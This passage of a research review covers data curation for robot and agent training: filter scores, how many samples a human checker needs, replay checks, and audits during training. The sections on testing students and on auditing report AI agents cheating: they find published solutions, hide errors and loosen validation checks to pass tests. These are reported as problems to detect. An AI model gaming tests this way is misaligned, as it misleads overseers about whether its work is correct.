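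On a simulated can-moving task with data from three human operators of different skill, policies trained on the filtered data did more than 10% better than policies trained on all of it. In another simulated task, Hejna and colleagues added 700 successful runs by a trained policy to 300 human demonstrations, and the method still worked. This is some evidence that the method works on machine-made trajectories, though only successful ones were added.

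The formula suggests that this score would work badly on a labeller's systematic errors. If a labeller makes random mistakes, the actions become harder to predict from the states and the score falls. If it always names the same wrong button in a dialog box, the label is perfectly predictable, and the score is as high as for the right button. The method would therefore remove random errors, which training can often average out, and keep systematic ones, which the policy learns. Hejna and colleagues note that it can also favour long pauses, which are predictable but achieve nothing.

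*SCIZOR* (2025) trains a model to predict progress, then removes steps with little progress, along with near-duplicates. The steps it flags mostly show slow motion, failed manipulation or pauses. It would probably keep a smooth, quick movement towards the wrong object.

### When a better detector produces a worse policy

Researchers often judge a filter by how many defects it finds. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) compared that measure with the success rate of the policy trained on the filtered data. In 64 of 80 simulated demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped a bowl. Filtering with the best detector (AUC 0.80) led to a policy that succeeded in 13.3% of trials, while filtering with a weaker one (AUC 0.64) led to a success rate of 90.0%.

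These figures should be interpreted cautiously. Every filter kept 60 demonstrations, but only 16 clean ones were available, so at least 44 of those kept were defective. Differences in the number of defects can't explain a 77-point gap, and results for one of the other filters had a standard deviation of 42 points across training runs.

Bedi's finding about length is more solid. Failed demonstrations ran for 500 steps and successful ones for about 325, and five metrics separated the two groups perfectly. After Bedi cut all the demonstrations to the same length, one of the five fell to 0.44, slightly worse than chance. A developer who tests a filter on recordings of unequal length like these may only be testing whether it detects length. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), a companion study, found that metrics based on actions alone missed structural errors, and that filtering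 with those metrics didn't help the policy.

### How many labels should a person check?

A human check of a random sample is the most direct way to estimate a labeller's error rate. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of 5% to within two percentage points requires a sample of about 460 (3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004). If the true rate is 20%, the same margin requires about 1,540. In *ANCHOR*, people disagreed with the judge on 13 of 100 accepted trajectories, which gives a margin of between six and seven points either way.

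The formula assumes that checks are independent, but steps from one trajectory often share an error. If a reviewer checks ten steps in each of 46 trajectories, and the correlation between errors within a trajectory is 0.2, the 460 checks give only as much information as about 164 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2 to 3.3 points. The reviewer's own mistakes also distort the estimate. If the reviewer has a 2% chance of misjudging any label, a true error rate of 5% will appear as 6.8%.

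A labeller with high average accuracy can still make serious errors in rare situations. Suppose it confuses two buttons in a dialog box that appears in 0.1% of all steps. A random sample of 460 steps has a 63% chance (0.999⁴⁶⁰) of containing no example of the dialog, and a reviewer would need to check about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. If the reviewer instead selects ten examples of the dialog, and the labeller is wrong 60% of the time there, the chance of finding no error is only about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰). Reviewers therefore do better to sample each type of action, program and task separately, although they can do this only for situations they think of.

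People can also review every trajectory if the dataset is small. In *JoyAI-Sim* (2026), operators judged robot trajectories generated in simulation. The system displayed these as human hand movements so that awkward ones were easier to spot. Of four training sets, the one that combined real demonstrations with operator-approved trajectories gave the highest success rates in both evaluation settings. This is direct evidence that human filtering can help with machine-made trajectories.

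### Second labellers and replay

A second labeller can reduce human work by letting reviewers check only the steps where the two labellers disagree. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of steps. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 18% of steps, and at most about 1% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they make the same mistake on 5% of steps, they disagree on only 10%, and nearly 6% of the agreed labels are wrong. A reviewer who checks only disagreements will miss these shared mistakes. The second case is probably closer to reality, since strong models that judge whether an attempt succeeded tend to be wrong about the same attempts.

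Replay checks a label against the behaviour of an environment instead of another model's output. *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang et al., 2026) uses replay to filter actions that an inverse dynamics model has inferred from generated robot video. It first discards clips that a vision-language model rates as physically implausible, then runs the inferred actions in a simulator and compares the simulated movement with the clip.

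A small classifier makes the comparison. Kim and colleagues trained it on real recordings paired with simulations of their true actions. For negative examples, they paired recordings with simulations from a different moment or attempt, so nobody had to label anything.

They trained policies on real recordings and 10,000 generated clips, with or without this filter, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations for 24 simulated tasks.

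| Fine-tuning data | No generated clips | Unfiltered clips | Filtered clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 demonstrations | 15.4% | 22.7% | 29.3% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 27.9% | 34.0% | 34.6% |

With 300 demonstrations, the filter added 6.6 points, about as much as the clips had added without it. With 1,200 trials per policy, chance in the trials is unlikely to explain this gain, though variation between training runs could still contribute. With 1,000 demonstrations, the filter added only 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Accurate fine-tuning data may have corrected the errors that the filter would have removed, much as training on clean data after noisy data helped the computer-use agents in *VideoAgentTrek*.

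The replay scene contains no objects, so this filter can check whether the arm moves as it does in the video but not whether the gripper holds anything. It also can't detect a wrong instruction, because the actions may match the video exactly even when the instruction describes a different task.

### Testing the student for unwanted habits

When a habit leaves no visible trace in the data, a developer can look for it in the trained student. The most useful tests are tasks where the habit and good behaviour lead to different actions, such as Dang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks or Holk and colleagues' requests for a different object. These tests need students of harmless teachers as controls, and several training runs, because the deletion results depended heavily on both.

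A student that shows no sign of a bad habit in testing may still have it. If the habit never appears in 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials. Tests will also usually miss habits that depend on an unknown trigger and habits that become common only with further training. The students in *Countdown-Code*, for example, almost never cheated until reinforcement learning began.

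### Auditing throughout training

Some developers now audit trajectories during training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) describes how the company does this for agents that write code and use software. Before training, a coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent works out what a correct solution requires, reads the attempts and compares its assessment with the results of the automatic tests. The tests may be incomplete if they pass a solution that the auditor considers wrong, or too strict if they fail one that it considers right.

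A separate agent then tries to cheat in every environment, for example by finding a copy of the published solution. The agent found many ways to cheat that had never appeared in training, and Xiaomi repeated the search and the repairs until the agent found no more. During training, the company regularly audits trajectories, and a grading agent sets the reward of confirmed cheats to zero. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout.

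With about 25,000 trajectories per training step, 2% would still be about 500. The figure also covers only the cheats that the auditors could confirm, not the ones they missed. But a confirmed cheat earned no reward, whereas the cheats in *Countdown-Code*, which made up 1.2% of the data, served as examples to imitate.

The grading agent also compares the quality of solutions that pass the tests. In Xiaomi's separate runs without it, agents increasingly hid errors or loosened validation checks to pass more tests. The grading agent used 12.7% of the compute in the larger model's reinforcement learning.

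### Records of where labels came from

A behavioural test can show that a student has a bad habit, but not which data caused it. The cause is easier to find with a provenance record, which should list, for each label, the model and version that produced it, the prompt, and any judge and threshold it passed. If the labels came from several models, a developer can then train a student without one model's labels and see whether the habit disappears.

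A record needs more detail than a broad description such as "human-annotated", which leaves out Claude's part in AgentNet. It should also cover the weights from which training started, because a fault in NoMaD could have reached AsyncVLA through them. It should name the base models as well, since the evidence for hidden transfer is strongest when teacher and student share one.

A record of which model wrote each label isn't enough by itself to find an error. It also helps little if one model wrote every label, because the developer has no other group of labels to compare them with.

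### What filtering costs

Filters remove good data along with bad, and the effect on the policy depends on how much data the task needs. Hejna and colleagues recorded 60 demonstrations of a robot putting a pen in a cup, half of them with deliberate mistakes. A policy trained on the highest-scoring half did far better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on all 60. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration reduced success at fitting a nut onto a peg, while about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube.

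A filter can do more harm by reducing the variety of the data than by reducing its volume. In the recycling-bin task, the score based on mutual information ranked sliding demonstrations above pick-up demonstrations, because the pick-up ones were less predictable. The filtered policies therefore kept the sliding strategy, which no longer worked. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, the filter that removed destructive plans left some prompts with no trajectories. Developers can catch some of these losses by counting how much a filter removes from each task and each strategy, as well as in total.

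Researchers can often keep a recording and skip only the flagged steps in training, as with AgentNet, or replace only the instruction, as Holk and colleagues did on a real robot. Kim and colleagues can also generate several clips for the same task and keep the one whose actions best match the movement it shows. Repairing a label saves the demonstration, but the new label needs checking too, because the same model will often repeat its mistake when given the same evidence.
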